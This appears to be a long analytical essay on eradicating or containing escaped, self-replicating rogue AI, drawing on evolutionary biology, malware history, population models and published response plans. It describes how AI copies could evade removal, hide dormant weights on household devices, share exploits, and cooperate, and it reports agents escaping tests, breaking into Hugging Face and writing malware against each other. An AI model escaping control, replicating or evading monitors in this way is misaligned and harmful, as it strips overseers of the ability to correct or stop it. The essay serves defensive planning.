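A population can grow without evolving. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of the population must differ, they must pass on their differences, and the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce.

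A thousand identical copies of one model don't meet the first condition. A countermeasure that stops one should stop them all, unless the computers they run on differ in a way that matters. A copy might survive because its computer happened to be off during a search, but its descendants would be as easy to find as any others, as was true of the rats on Henderson Island.

Copies of a rogue AI can become different if someone retrains one of them, or if a copy changes its own instructions, stored memories or tools and passes the changes on. Researchers have also built neural networks that copy themselves. According to *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, an outside program did the copying and added the mutations in most earlier experiments.

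*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that to evolve into successors to humans, computers would have to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. The tests above measure progress only towards the first requirement.

### The argument for complete control

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in the journal *PNAS* that AI systems may soon evolve in the full biological sense. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with the biologist John Maynard Smith. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the systems that copy themselves best become common whether or not anyone wants them.

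One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry recounts that the programs evolved parasites, and then parasites of those parasites.

Müller and colleagues argue that an imperfect control on an evolving organism undermines itself by "putting the strongest selection pressure on the organism to circumvent" it. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in this way. The researchers expect any control of evolving AI that is less than fully effective to favour systems that can get round it.

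Suppose 10,000 copies of a rogue AI are running, and ten have an inherited trait that halves their chance of being caught. Each week, defenders delete 60 per cent of the ordinary copies and 30 per cent of the evasive ones, and every survivor then makes one more copy.

| Week | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 2,619 | 75 | 2,694 |
| 12 | 687 | 567 | 1,254 |
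| 18 | 180 | 4,269 | 4,449 |
| 21 | 92 | 11,714 | 11,806 |

The defenders seem to be winning for the first twelve weeks, but by week 21 there are more copies than at the start, and more than 99 per cent of them are evasive. If no copy had a trait to pass on, the same effort would have left about 92 copies by then, and the number would still be falling.

AI might also evolve to escape control more easily than bacteria or farm animals do. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape, while animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't, such as the taste of milk or the colour of fur. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could also pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations.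 Rob Brooks's *The evolution of AI*, published by Open Forum, compares this to bacteria that copy resistance genes from quite different lineages. A language model could predict what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it.

Müller and colleagues don't think the danger depends on AI reaching human intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates mammals. They also expect an efficient replicator to eventually divert resources that people need, which would make it unsafe to hold the population at any size.

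Some evolutionary biologists want to stop uncontrolled AI replication before it begins. Their proposals include requiring human permission before a system can reproduce and treating variants of a model as genetic material. A press release from Szathmáry's institute calls for centralised control that is "absolute and complete". In 2021, *Robot Evolution* similarly recommended that evolving robots reproduce only in a central, supervised facility.

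### How far the comparison with antibiotics goes

The smallpox campaign showed that imperfect control doesn't always backfire. Control selects for escape only if some variant can escape and pass that ability on.

Defenders also don't have to catch every copy at once. If they deleted 75 per cent of the ordinary copies and 55 per cent of the evasive ones each week, the ordinary copies would halve weekly and the evasive ones would fall by a tenth, leaving about one evasive copy after 22 weeks. Bomford and O'Brien's first condition for eradicating pests is that removal must outpace reproduction, and here it has to hold for the type that is hardest to catch.

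But those 22 weeks could be a serious problem, because they give the survivors time to find a method of evasion that the defenders haven't planned for. The example assumes that no new type appears, and Müller and colleagues have good reason to doubt that assumption for software that can redesign itself. "Unless 100% efficient" is too strict as a rule, but it may be a sensible aim if copies can change faster than defenders can respond.

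Müller and colleagues' argument about resistance supports total control and counts against deliberately leaving some copies alive. Oncologists who favour containment start from the same problem, but their case depends on sensitive cells slowing resistant ones, and Müller and colleagues don't rely on any such benefit from survivors. A tolerated population would be another case of imperfect control. Something would have to hold it at the tolerated size, copies that could evade that measure would spread, and the survivors would go on changing.

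Gating replication is less useful once a system has escaped, because any control responders apply after that is likely to be incomplete. It also does little about published models, since anyone who has downloaded one can copy and alter it.

### Boudry's distinction between bred and feral systems

Boudry accepts that natural selection can work on software. But he thinks that people still breed today's AI systems, and that selection by people doesn't tend to make AI selfish. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich developed this argument in a 2025 paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, which replied to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks had argued that competition between companies and between armed forces already amounts to natural selection and will favour deceptive, power-seeking AI.

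In biology, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. By that test AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made most of them friendly by not letting aggressive dogs reproduce. Companies similarly retrain chatbots that behave dangerously. Fierce competition doesn't have to prevent this, since airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer.

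Boudry applies the same test to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and that Müller and colleagues see as moving towards an ecosystem. Its versions produce successors largely according to their scores on coding tests, which people chose.

Müller and colleagues object that no one centrally controls openly available models. Even if a company selects for obedience, later users may select for attacking others or evading filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without any central programme, and that a system bred for attack serves its breeder's purposes. This is a reasonable answer about where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't help much with removing rogue AI. A criminal who keeps the copies that security software misses is selecting for evasion as effectively as blind selection would.

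### An arms race with escaped systems

Boudry thinks the danger is further off, but he finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases them. He agrees that they would probably be very hard to eradicate, and that trying to eradicate them would favour the ones that are hardest to destroy.

Boudry doesn't expect feral AI to cause a catastrophe. He sees malware as the closest precedent and calls it a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software. Viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s, and some alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have kept adapting too, and neither side has won. Boudry expects the same with feral AI, and he wants well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones. He thinks feral AI could become an existential threat only if one system improved itself so fast that nobody had time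 to respond, which he finds very implausible. Parasites and predators rarely drive their hosts or prey extinct.

The outcome he describes is closer to control, in the public health sense, than to the containment that oncologists propose. The hunters would act more like an immune system than like sensitive tumour cells. They would presumably delete every rogue copy they found, and the copies that remained would be ones they had missed.

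Malware is useful evidence, but it doesn't justify as much confidence as Boudry places in it. Forty years without a catastrophe can't rule out a yearly risk of 1 per cent, just as a quiet decade of containment can't. People also write most malware and decide what it should do, so its record is weak evidence about software that could plan its own evasion. And while a parasite that wipes out its host dies with it, a rogue AI population would have that reason for restraint only as long as it needed people to supply electricity and working computers.

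Boudry's estimate of how long evolution takes also depends on the trait. He writes that a drive for dominance would need either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, which seems right for a complicated motive that has to develop from nothing. Evasion can spread much faster if a few copies already have it, and in the example above it took 21 generations.

One commenter on his essay made a point that supports his argument. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they are still more inclined to lick people than bite them. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep some of the docility that developers trained into them. This seems plausible for the first copies, but less so for later ones if docile copies were easier to shut down.

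### The exchange in PNAS

In *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary in PNAS, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime". They replied in the same journal in July 2026, in *Reply to Boudry*, that nobody can be sure of the timing, and that the possible collapse of society justifies planning for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This is a form of the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration adopted for environmental damage.

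Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for extra deaths from air pollution where countries avoided nuclear power, and for blindness that genetically modified rice could have prevented. But he allows that a narrower rule might be reasonable for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. Whether that rule applies depends on how likely a rogue AI population is to cause such harm, which the two sides dispute.

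They also disagree about whether breeders can trust what they breed. Müller and colleagues argue that testers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and will miss rare, catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a hidden fault in an AI model is present in every copy, so it can endanger far more people than a hidden fault in one dog.

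The reply warns that systems able to deceive people could gain leverage over them, and through it the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, a behavior they learned from human writing. In his view, deception requires something at stake, and a model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. *Instrumental succession*, an article from August 2026, similarly objects that much speculation about AI assumes machines will behave like organisms. Commenters on Boudry's essay disagreed with him, and one cited the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A system that escapes to complete an assigned task can be just as hard to remove as one with an evolved drive to survive.

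The two sides are closer on replication. The reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation. Müller and colleagues accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but doubts that anyone could foresee every way such agents might arise. Neither side proposes tolerating escaped systems as a deliberate strategy.

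### Measuring when a system could become a lineage

A ban on evolvable systems needs a way to recognise them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to enforce without measurements. They would examine an AI model together with its tools and surroundings, and ask about five properties:

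- whether it can start copies of itself
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to those copies
- whether these can change, for example by rewriting or retraining
- whether anything favours some variants over others, such as rewards, market success or evading removal
- whether it has access to the outside world, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

The first four closely match Lewontin's conditions, with copying added, and the fifth is about whether the process could run outside a laboratory. Rana and Singh ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" A weaker model with a persistent memory and access to cloud computers might be more likely to become one than a highly capable model that can't copy itself.

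They would make release depend on fixed limits. A system could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, for instance, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. They don't give a numerical threshold for each property. The limits also wouldn't constrain a developer who ignored the rules or a thief who stole a model.

Their proposal for record-keeping could help even after an escape. Developers of high-impact systems would keep a history of each system's instructions, memories, tools and modifications. If rogue copies reappeared after a removal campaign, investigators could compare them with those records and with copies captured earlier. They would need to tell survivors from new arrivals, as the DNA tests did on Henderson Island, because survivors would mean the next search had to be more thorough, and new arrivals would mean the original leak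 was still open.

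## Whether rogue AI systems would hold one another back

Containing rogue AI through competition would mean leaving ordinary copies running so that they hold back the copies that are best at evading removal. Nobody can test this directly yet, because the full escape of an AI system is still hypothetical, as Sourbut (2026) points out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. The evidence comes from malware, tests of AI agents in groups, and a mathematical model from October 2026.

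### Competition for computers

In the logistic model, if rogue copies used 1 per cent of the computers that could run them, leaving the ordinary copies alone would delay the evasive ones by less than 1 per cent. Containment therefore works only if computers are scarce.

Criminals who run malware compete for machines. ITPro's *Criminal gangs engage in turf war over botnets* describes a report by the security company Kaspersky on the gangs behind three worms, Warezov, Zhelatin and Bagle. Each gang sold spammers the use of its infected computers, and forced the others' malware off victims' machines to gain more computers. Programs that mine cryptocurrency compete for processing power inside a single machine, and Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* shows samples whose code shuts down rival miners. Two mining groups, Kinsing and 8220, push each other off the same servers, sometimes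 several times a day, according to PC Gamer's *Crypto-hackers have to play 'capture-the-flag in the cloud' to exploit victims' servers*.

It is less clear how much this rivalry slows each competitor. In late 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of poorly secured household devices and formed a botnet, a network of infected machines under one operator's control. Its code became public, and *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* counts dozens of later variants. Griffioen and Doerr found that Mirai's descendants targeted many of the same internet addresses. But *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023), which tracked the later botnets Hajime and Mozi for more than eight months, found very little overlap between the addresses they infected. Either the two targeted different devices, or whichever infected a device first kept the other out, and a count of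 infected addresses can't show which.

Removing one competitor can let another expand, as Viossat and Noble suggested for tumours. The FBI did something like this by accident in 2025 when it took down one botnet, freeing nearly 95,000 devices. A rival botnet called Aisuru soon took over more than a quarter of them. This looks like competitive release, since the first botnet had apparently been keeping Aisuru off at least 24,000 devices. The account is second-hand, from Cryptopolitan's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

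Even so, it is a poor argument for containment. Leaving the first botnet alone would have kept 95,000 devices in criminal hands to keep 24,000 from Aisuru. Defenders can also repair the weakness that let the malware in, which doctors mostly can't do. That lowers the carrying capacity for every type of malware at once. After a later takedown of four botnets, one expert told SC Media that nobody had secured the devices, so attackers could target them again.

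Rivalry could also make rogue systems harder to remove. PC Gamer's article quotes Trend Micro's finding that the mining groups keep getting better at resisting deletion by competitors. A program that a rival can't delete is probably hard for a security team to delete too, so leaving rivals to fight would favour the trait that containment is supposed to keep rare.

Nobody knows how soon rogue AI would run short of computers. Large models need expensive chips, which are scarce and usually closely watched. But Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. In their tests, a nine-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. A population that could live on ordinary household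 devices would probably stay far below its carrying capacity for a long time. During that time, removing the ordinary copies would do almost nothing to speed up the spread of evasive ones, which favours eradication. The most likely competitor on those devices would in any case be criminal malware, which few people would want to protect.

### What it costs a copy to hide

Zhou and Freeman give some reason to expect that rogue copies would grow more slowly if they ran where they were hard to remove. A population spread across household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, but it might take days to double.

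AI models also run slowly on such devices. According to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter's account of the same study, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a page of text would take more than 20 minutes.

Slower replication helps containment only if the fast copies crowd out the slow ones. A copy in a data centre doesn't take up a TV box, so leaving it running would do little to stop another copy from spreading through people's homes. But slower replication does help eradication. If the population doubles every four days, defenders can stop it growing by removing about 16 per cent of the copies a day, whereas if it doubled daily they would have to remove half.

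Other ways of evading removal may have only minor drawbacks. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes how the botnet's new software finds its controllers through records on the Ethereum blockchain, which the authorities can't seize as they would an ordinary server. It is unclear whether that slowed the botnet. A rogue AI might also use its evasive methods only while defenders were searching for it, and so avoid the drawbacks during a pause.

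### Tricks that rivals can copy

The two-type model assumes that cells pass resistance only to their offspring. This assumption fails for malware, because even rival malware authors copy one another's methods. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a variant of Aisuru called Kimwolf introduced a way to reach devices hidden behind a home or office network. On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the vulnerability Kimwolf was using. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets have since appeared that copy its method and compete for the same devices.

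AI agents can share attack methods directly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they posted discoveries on a message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents attacked with exploits that other agents had shared.

A small addition to the two-type model shows how much this matters. Let s be the number of ordinary copies that each evasive copy converts per day when every copy around it is ordinary. If defenders hold the population at its tolerated size, N∗, each evasive copy gives rise to new ones at the rate

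r(1 − N∗/K) + s(1 − R/N∗)

where R is the number of evasive copies, K the carrying capacity and r the growth rate with unlimited room. If defenders instead remove every ordinary copy, nobody is left to convert and the rate is r(1 − R/K). Subtracting the rate under containment from the rate after removal gives

(N∗ − R)(r/K − s/N∗)

Containment slows the evasive copies only if s, the rate at which each one successfully shares its trick, is less than rN∗/K. Suppose that the copies double every three days with unlimited room and that the tolerated population fills a tenth of the carrying capacity. Containment then speeds the spread of evasive copies if each one successfully shares its trick more than once in 43 days. If the population fills half the capacity, the limit is once in about nine days. A message takes seconds, so copies willing to share would easily exceed either limit, and every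 ordinary copy that defenders had spared would be a potential recruit.

### Copies that help one another

AI agents can also be rivals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will soon meet one another much more often in shared software projects and markets. In one test, agents that didn't know about each other had to convert the same system into different programming languages. They wrote self-replicating malware within four hours and tried to disable one another, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*.

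In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the agents had much the same goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation says there is currently no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. These cases suggest that agents fight when their tasks conflict and cooperate when their aims match. Copies of one escaped system would probably start with the same aims, though later changes could set them against each other. If copies cooperate, survivors help the evasive type, and containment has no competition to rely on.

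Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of rogue AI systems. They count only active systems that can help add more, so stolen weights stored on a disk don't count. The population can grow by starting new copies, using stolen accounts to run more agents, or recruiting systems that are already running. Systems leave the population when they run out of computing budget, lose access, or a defender shuts them down.

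Suppose first that every copy works alone. In each round, it has a chance q of succeeding and adds k new copies on average if it does, while a share m of the population is lost. The population then changes at a rate proportional to

N(kq − m)

Without collaboration, doubling the number of copies, N, doubles both the gains and the losses. There is therefore no critical population size, and whether a population grows or shrinks depends only on whether q is above m/k.

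Now suppose that all the copies work together on one attempt per round, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds k copies for each existing member. The rate of change becomes proportional to

N[kp(N) − m]

The chance of success now depends on the number of copies. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper resolves a fixed fraction of the cases that still fail, but it takes B times as much work, where B is the number of branches at each step. If the work that a population can do is proportional to its size, it needs B times as many copies to go one level deeper. The chance of failure therefore falls as a power of N:

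1 − p(N) = [1 − p(1)] × N^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much the copies gain by collaborating.

As an illustration, let a single copy succeed 5 per cent of the time and let β be 0.05, so that p(N) = 1 − 0.95N^(−0.05). A hundred copies then succeed 25 per cent of the time, and ten thousand succeed 40 per cent of the time. If each success adds half as many copies again (k = 0.5), gains and losses balance when

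N = [0.95/(1 − 2m)]^20

This is the critical population size, and it rises very steeply with the share of copies lost.

| Share of copies lost per round (m) | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 31 |
| 15% | 450 |
| 20% | 9,800 |
| 25% | 376,000 |

### Removing enough copies

Defenders facing such a population don't have to catch every copy. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and defenders remove 20 per cent of them each round. The population is just above its critical size, so it grows slowly. If a single large sweep deletes 9,000 copies, the remaining 1,000 shrink by about 4 per cent in the next round and faster after that, even though defenders still remove only 20 per cent each round. On average, one copy is left after about 82 rounds.

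Defenders could also skip the sweep and raise the share they remove from 20 to 25 per cent. The critical size would rise to 376,000, and the 10,000 copies would start to shrink by about 5 per cent a round.

Conservationists hope to use the same effect against invasive mammals, which might then die out without further intervention, according to *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* Rogue copies would still require intervention, because the critical size in the example depends on defenders continuing to remove 20 per cent a round. If they removed only 10 per cent after the sweep, the critical size would fall to 31, and the 1,000 survivors would grow by about 6 per cent a round.

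Collaboration can reverse competitive release. Suppose the example has two types, with 10 of the 10,000 copies being evasive, so that defenders remove only 10 per cent of those each round. While the whole population works together, the evasive copies grow by about 10 per cent a round. If defenders delete all the ordinary copies, the ten evasive ones are left alone below their critical size of 31 and shrink by about 2 per cent a round. The defenders would have to act within about a dozen rounds, before the evasive copies reached 31.

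### Why a held population would not stay put

Containment would be much harder if copies of a rogue AI cooperated. In a crowded tumour, extra cells slow growth, so if a constant dose balances growth at one size, the tumour tends to return to that size after a small disturbance. Cooperating copies grow faster when there are more of them. If defenders remove a fixed 20 per cent a round, the population stays constant only at 9,800, and after any disturbance it moves further from that size.

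The growth could be hard to notice. On average, a population of 11,000 would take about 120 rounds to reach 20,000, but only another 80 to reach 100,000. For most of the early rounds, the defenders would think containment was working.

The equation also tracks only averages. A population at the critical size of 9,800 loses 1,960 copies every round, and a successful attempt adds 4,900 at once. The population therefore has a 40 per cent chance of ending the next round at about 12,700 and a 60 per cent chance of ending at about 7,800.

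Defenders could respond by removing more copies whenever the population grew. Holding 20,000 copies steady would take a removal rate of 21 per cent a round, barely more than before. But the same effort would shrink a population of 10,000, and the job gets easier as the population gets smaller, so defenders would have no reason to stop at a tolerated size.

### How far to trust the model

Crawley and Tanaka don't offer the model as a precise prediction, and they say it can't show whether any current population is near a threshold. The critical size is extremely sensitive to β. Their estimates of β, based on OpenAI's results for one, four and sixteen agents writing exploits for known software vulnerabilities, were between 0.025 and 0.069. At a removal rate of 20 per cent, those values would put the critical size in the example anywhere from about 780 copies to 96 million. Each estimate rests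 on three data points, and none of the tasks involved adding new copies.

Tests also involve far fewer agents than developers can use in practice. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a developer who tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, although a population of more than about 460 of the same agents would grow.

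The model holds each copy's abilities fixed, so it does not cover a threat that evolves. If a single copy's chance of success rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the critical size at a 20 per cent removal rate would fall from 9,800 to about 3,300. A population of 5,000 copies that had been shrinking would start to grow again. If the chance rose above 40 per cent, there would be no critical size, and defenders would have to catch every copy.

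The model also assumes that there are always more computers to take over, so a population above the critical size grows forever. Real copies would eventually run short of computers, and the kind of competition that containment depends on could then begin, but only after the population had become very large.

Crawley and Tanaka consider a version in which coordination breaks down in large groups. With one set of figures, a population grows only if it has between about 760 and 2,600 copies. Larger populations shrink back towards 2,600, so that size is stable. This version is the most favorable to containment, since the population would limit itself. But Crawley and Tanaka point out that the copies could avoid the coordination problem by splitting into independent groups. People also might not be able to tolerate 2,600 copies.

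The share of copies lost may also change with population size. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that larger populations might be easier to detect, which would help hold them in check. But a growing population could equally overwhelm a fixed number of defenders, who would then remove a smaller share of it.

### Variants designed on purpose

Larger populations of tumour cells or pathogens produce more chance mutants. Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to improve by design, which would weaken the link between population size and new variants.

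Zhou and Freeman say that an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself, which ordinary malware can't do. According to Banyan Hill, the researchers had successive instances of a small model try to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each inherited notes on the earlier attempts. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. People have indeed been customising Mirai for years, but a botnet that needs a programmer for each new variant changes only as fast as the programmer works.

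If the chance of devising a new way to evade defenders rises with the number of copies as p(N) does in the example, 10,000 copies are only about eight times as likely as one copy to succeed in a given round. Cutting the population from 10,000 to 100 would reduce the supply of chance mutants by 99 per cent, but would reduce the chance of a designed variant only from 40 to 25 per cent. Keeping the population small would therefore give much less protection than it does against bacteria.

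This also counts against waiting for a remnant to die out. The 1,000 survivors in the earlier example make about 19 successful joint attempts on average while dwindling to one. If devising a new method of evasion were ten times as hard as adding copies, they would have about an 85 per cent chance of doing it at least once before they disappeared. If it were a hundred times as hard, the chance would be about 17 per cent. Defenders may not have to catch every copy, but they would be wise to keep hunting the survivors instead of relying on the threshold.

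### Whether the survivors could be harmless

Even a population of rogue copies that never grew might do steady damage. At the critical size of 9,800, the copies would add an average of 1,960 every round to replace those that defenders removed. Each addition would mean another computer broken into, another account stolen or another AI system recruited. A tumour of constant size also replaces dying cells, but within a patient who already has the disease, whereas the rogue copies would keep finding new victims.

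People have tolerated this sort of threat for years in the case of botnets, mostly because removing them is difficult, and the harm has grown. John Gallagher of Viakoo Labs, a security company, told SC Media that attacks in which botnets flood a target with traffic now do so much damage that limiting the effects is no longer enough and defenders need to eradicate the bots.

A small population of rogue copies might do no harm if it only ran on spare devices. But no one has evidence about what the copies would do, and a few capable ones might be as dangerous as many. People may have to live with such copies anyway. 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026) relays from the Guardian a passage of the Anthropic study in which the researchers urge people to make their systems harder for replicators to spread through and to prepare for a world in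 which nobody can get rid of them.

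## Response plans for rogue AI and the strategy each follows

Most published plans for dealing with rogue AI follow the computer security practice of isolating a threat and then removing it. Hardly anyone proposes sparing ordinary copies of the AI so that they can hold back evasive ones. The plans differ more over how much damage responders should accept and what to do if some copies survive.

### Isolation first, then removal

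In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divided computer incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, follows nearly the same order for catastrophic AI incidents but leaves detection to others.

Ross Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, calls the first part of the response "containment", but he means isolation. Responders cut the system off from whatever it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or electrical power. They don't have to destroy it at this point ("survival in a contained state is permissible"). But they should neutralise it before they lift the restrictions, because otherwise it would probably be about as dangerous as before.

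A hostile system could make that very difficult. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden its weights on household devices, along with a program that restarts the system when it detects signs that the restrictions are easing. The restarted system would know why its first attempt failed.

Suppose there are 500 dormant copies and a search has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. The search will miss five on average, and the chance that it finds them all is less than 1 per cent. A second search, just as good and independent of the first, raises the chance of finding them all to 95 per cent. But a copy that one search misses is probably somewhere the next search will overlook too, so the improvement would be smaller.

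Like HIV in resting immune cells, dormant copies don't reproduce, so they can't evolve. Doctors control HIV by keeping the patient on drugs for life. Gruetzemacher considers an equivalent for AI, either leaving networks disconnected indefinitely or replacing all the hardware. He thinks it would work, but doubts that people would do it unless the incident had nearly destroyed them. He also accepts that recovery could begin while an isolated system survives, although it would be harder. His plan comes closest to tolerating a remnant here, but it still aims to stop the system from acting at all.

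### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher wants different responses to accidental and adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, no AI system is trying to escape. For example, many systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. He proposes a circuit breaker that automatically stops the systems, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices. People can restart the systems once they have found and fixed the cause.

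For an adversarial incident, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, Gruetzemacher proposes escalating in steps, each needing approval from a higher authority. Each restriction would stay in place until responders had verified that the threat was gone. The mildest measures disrupt at most one data centre. The next shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. The most severe shut down power and factories, which would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water.

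Escalating in steps has the same drawback as starting an antibiotic at a weak dose, because a rogue population that faces mild measures first could move out of reach of the stronger ones. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a sophisticated system may already have spread to consumer devices by the time the authorities shut down data centres.

But a drastic response to a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe, so he wants proportionate steps. A sensible compromise would be to begin with the strongest measures that do little harm if the alarm is false. For example, shutting down all of one developer's experiments would cost money and delay its work, but it probably wouldn't kill anyone.

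### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he considered only measures that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help, and judged none of them reliable.

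One option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space. The electromagnetic pulse creates high voltages that can destroy electronic equipment. But the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings also weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows cut it tenfold. Nobody could know without trying it how much equipment would survive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

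An electromagnetic pulse used against a rogue AI could do more harm to the defenders than to the AI. Power grids are vulnerable because long cables pick up more of the energy, and people would need electricity and communications to deal with any surviving copies. Chemotherapy can create a similar problem by killing the immune cells that would have attacked the resistant cancer cells left behind.

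Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States would have to persuade or force the large companies that carry most traffic to stop routing it, and many of them are probably based abroad. The country has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run nine of its 12 groups of central servers. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, and stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day.

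Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the AI might find other routes. At best, a shutdown would isolate the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to coordinate.

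Vermeer thinks specialised AI is relatively more promising, though highly speculative. He describes a "hunter/killer" program that would search infected computers for the rogue AI and delete it, which is close to what Boudry hopes well-behaved AI will do. Such a program could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. But to succeed, the program might need as much independence as its target, and people could then lose control of it too. Gruetzemacher would use such programs mainly to remove what is left after isolation, because they can't cut off an AI's power or network connection straight away.

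These conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer sets aside local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better where responders can identify specific targets. He concludes that governments should prepare joint responses and, above all, prevent such a crisis from starting.

### Digital vermin

Vermeer's remaining idea, "digital vermin", is the only one of these plans that uses competition. These self-copying programs would colonise computers and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. He compares releasing them to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem.

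Suppose that a small rogue population would double every four days if it had plenty of computers, but vermin occupy 90 per cent of the computers it could use. In the logistic model, it would then take 40 days to double. Defenders could stop its growth by removing about 2 per cent of its copies a day instead of 16 per cent.

This is not containment, because the competitors come from outside the harmful population and are meant to help remove it. It is more like treating mice for malaria while starving the resistant parasites of a nutrient.

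But extra competition helps a patient only if it does less harm than the disease, and vermin that filled 90 per cent of the available computers would leave their owners with very little use of them. The vermin would also have to modify themselves to keep up with the AI, which would make them another evolving population. Those that spread best would be the hardest for the AI or people to delete, so people could remove the AI and still be left with the vermin. Vermeer would ideally include an off switch but considers it optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

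### A crisis exercise

RAND has also run an exercise, called Robot Insurgency, to simulate the decisions officials would face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. In total, 50 people, including current and former government officials, played senior members of the US government advising the president. In the scenario's first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

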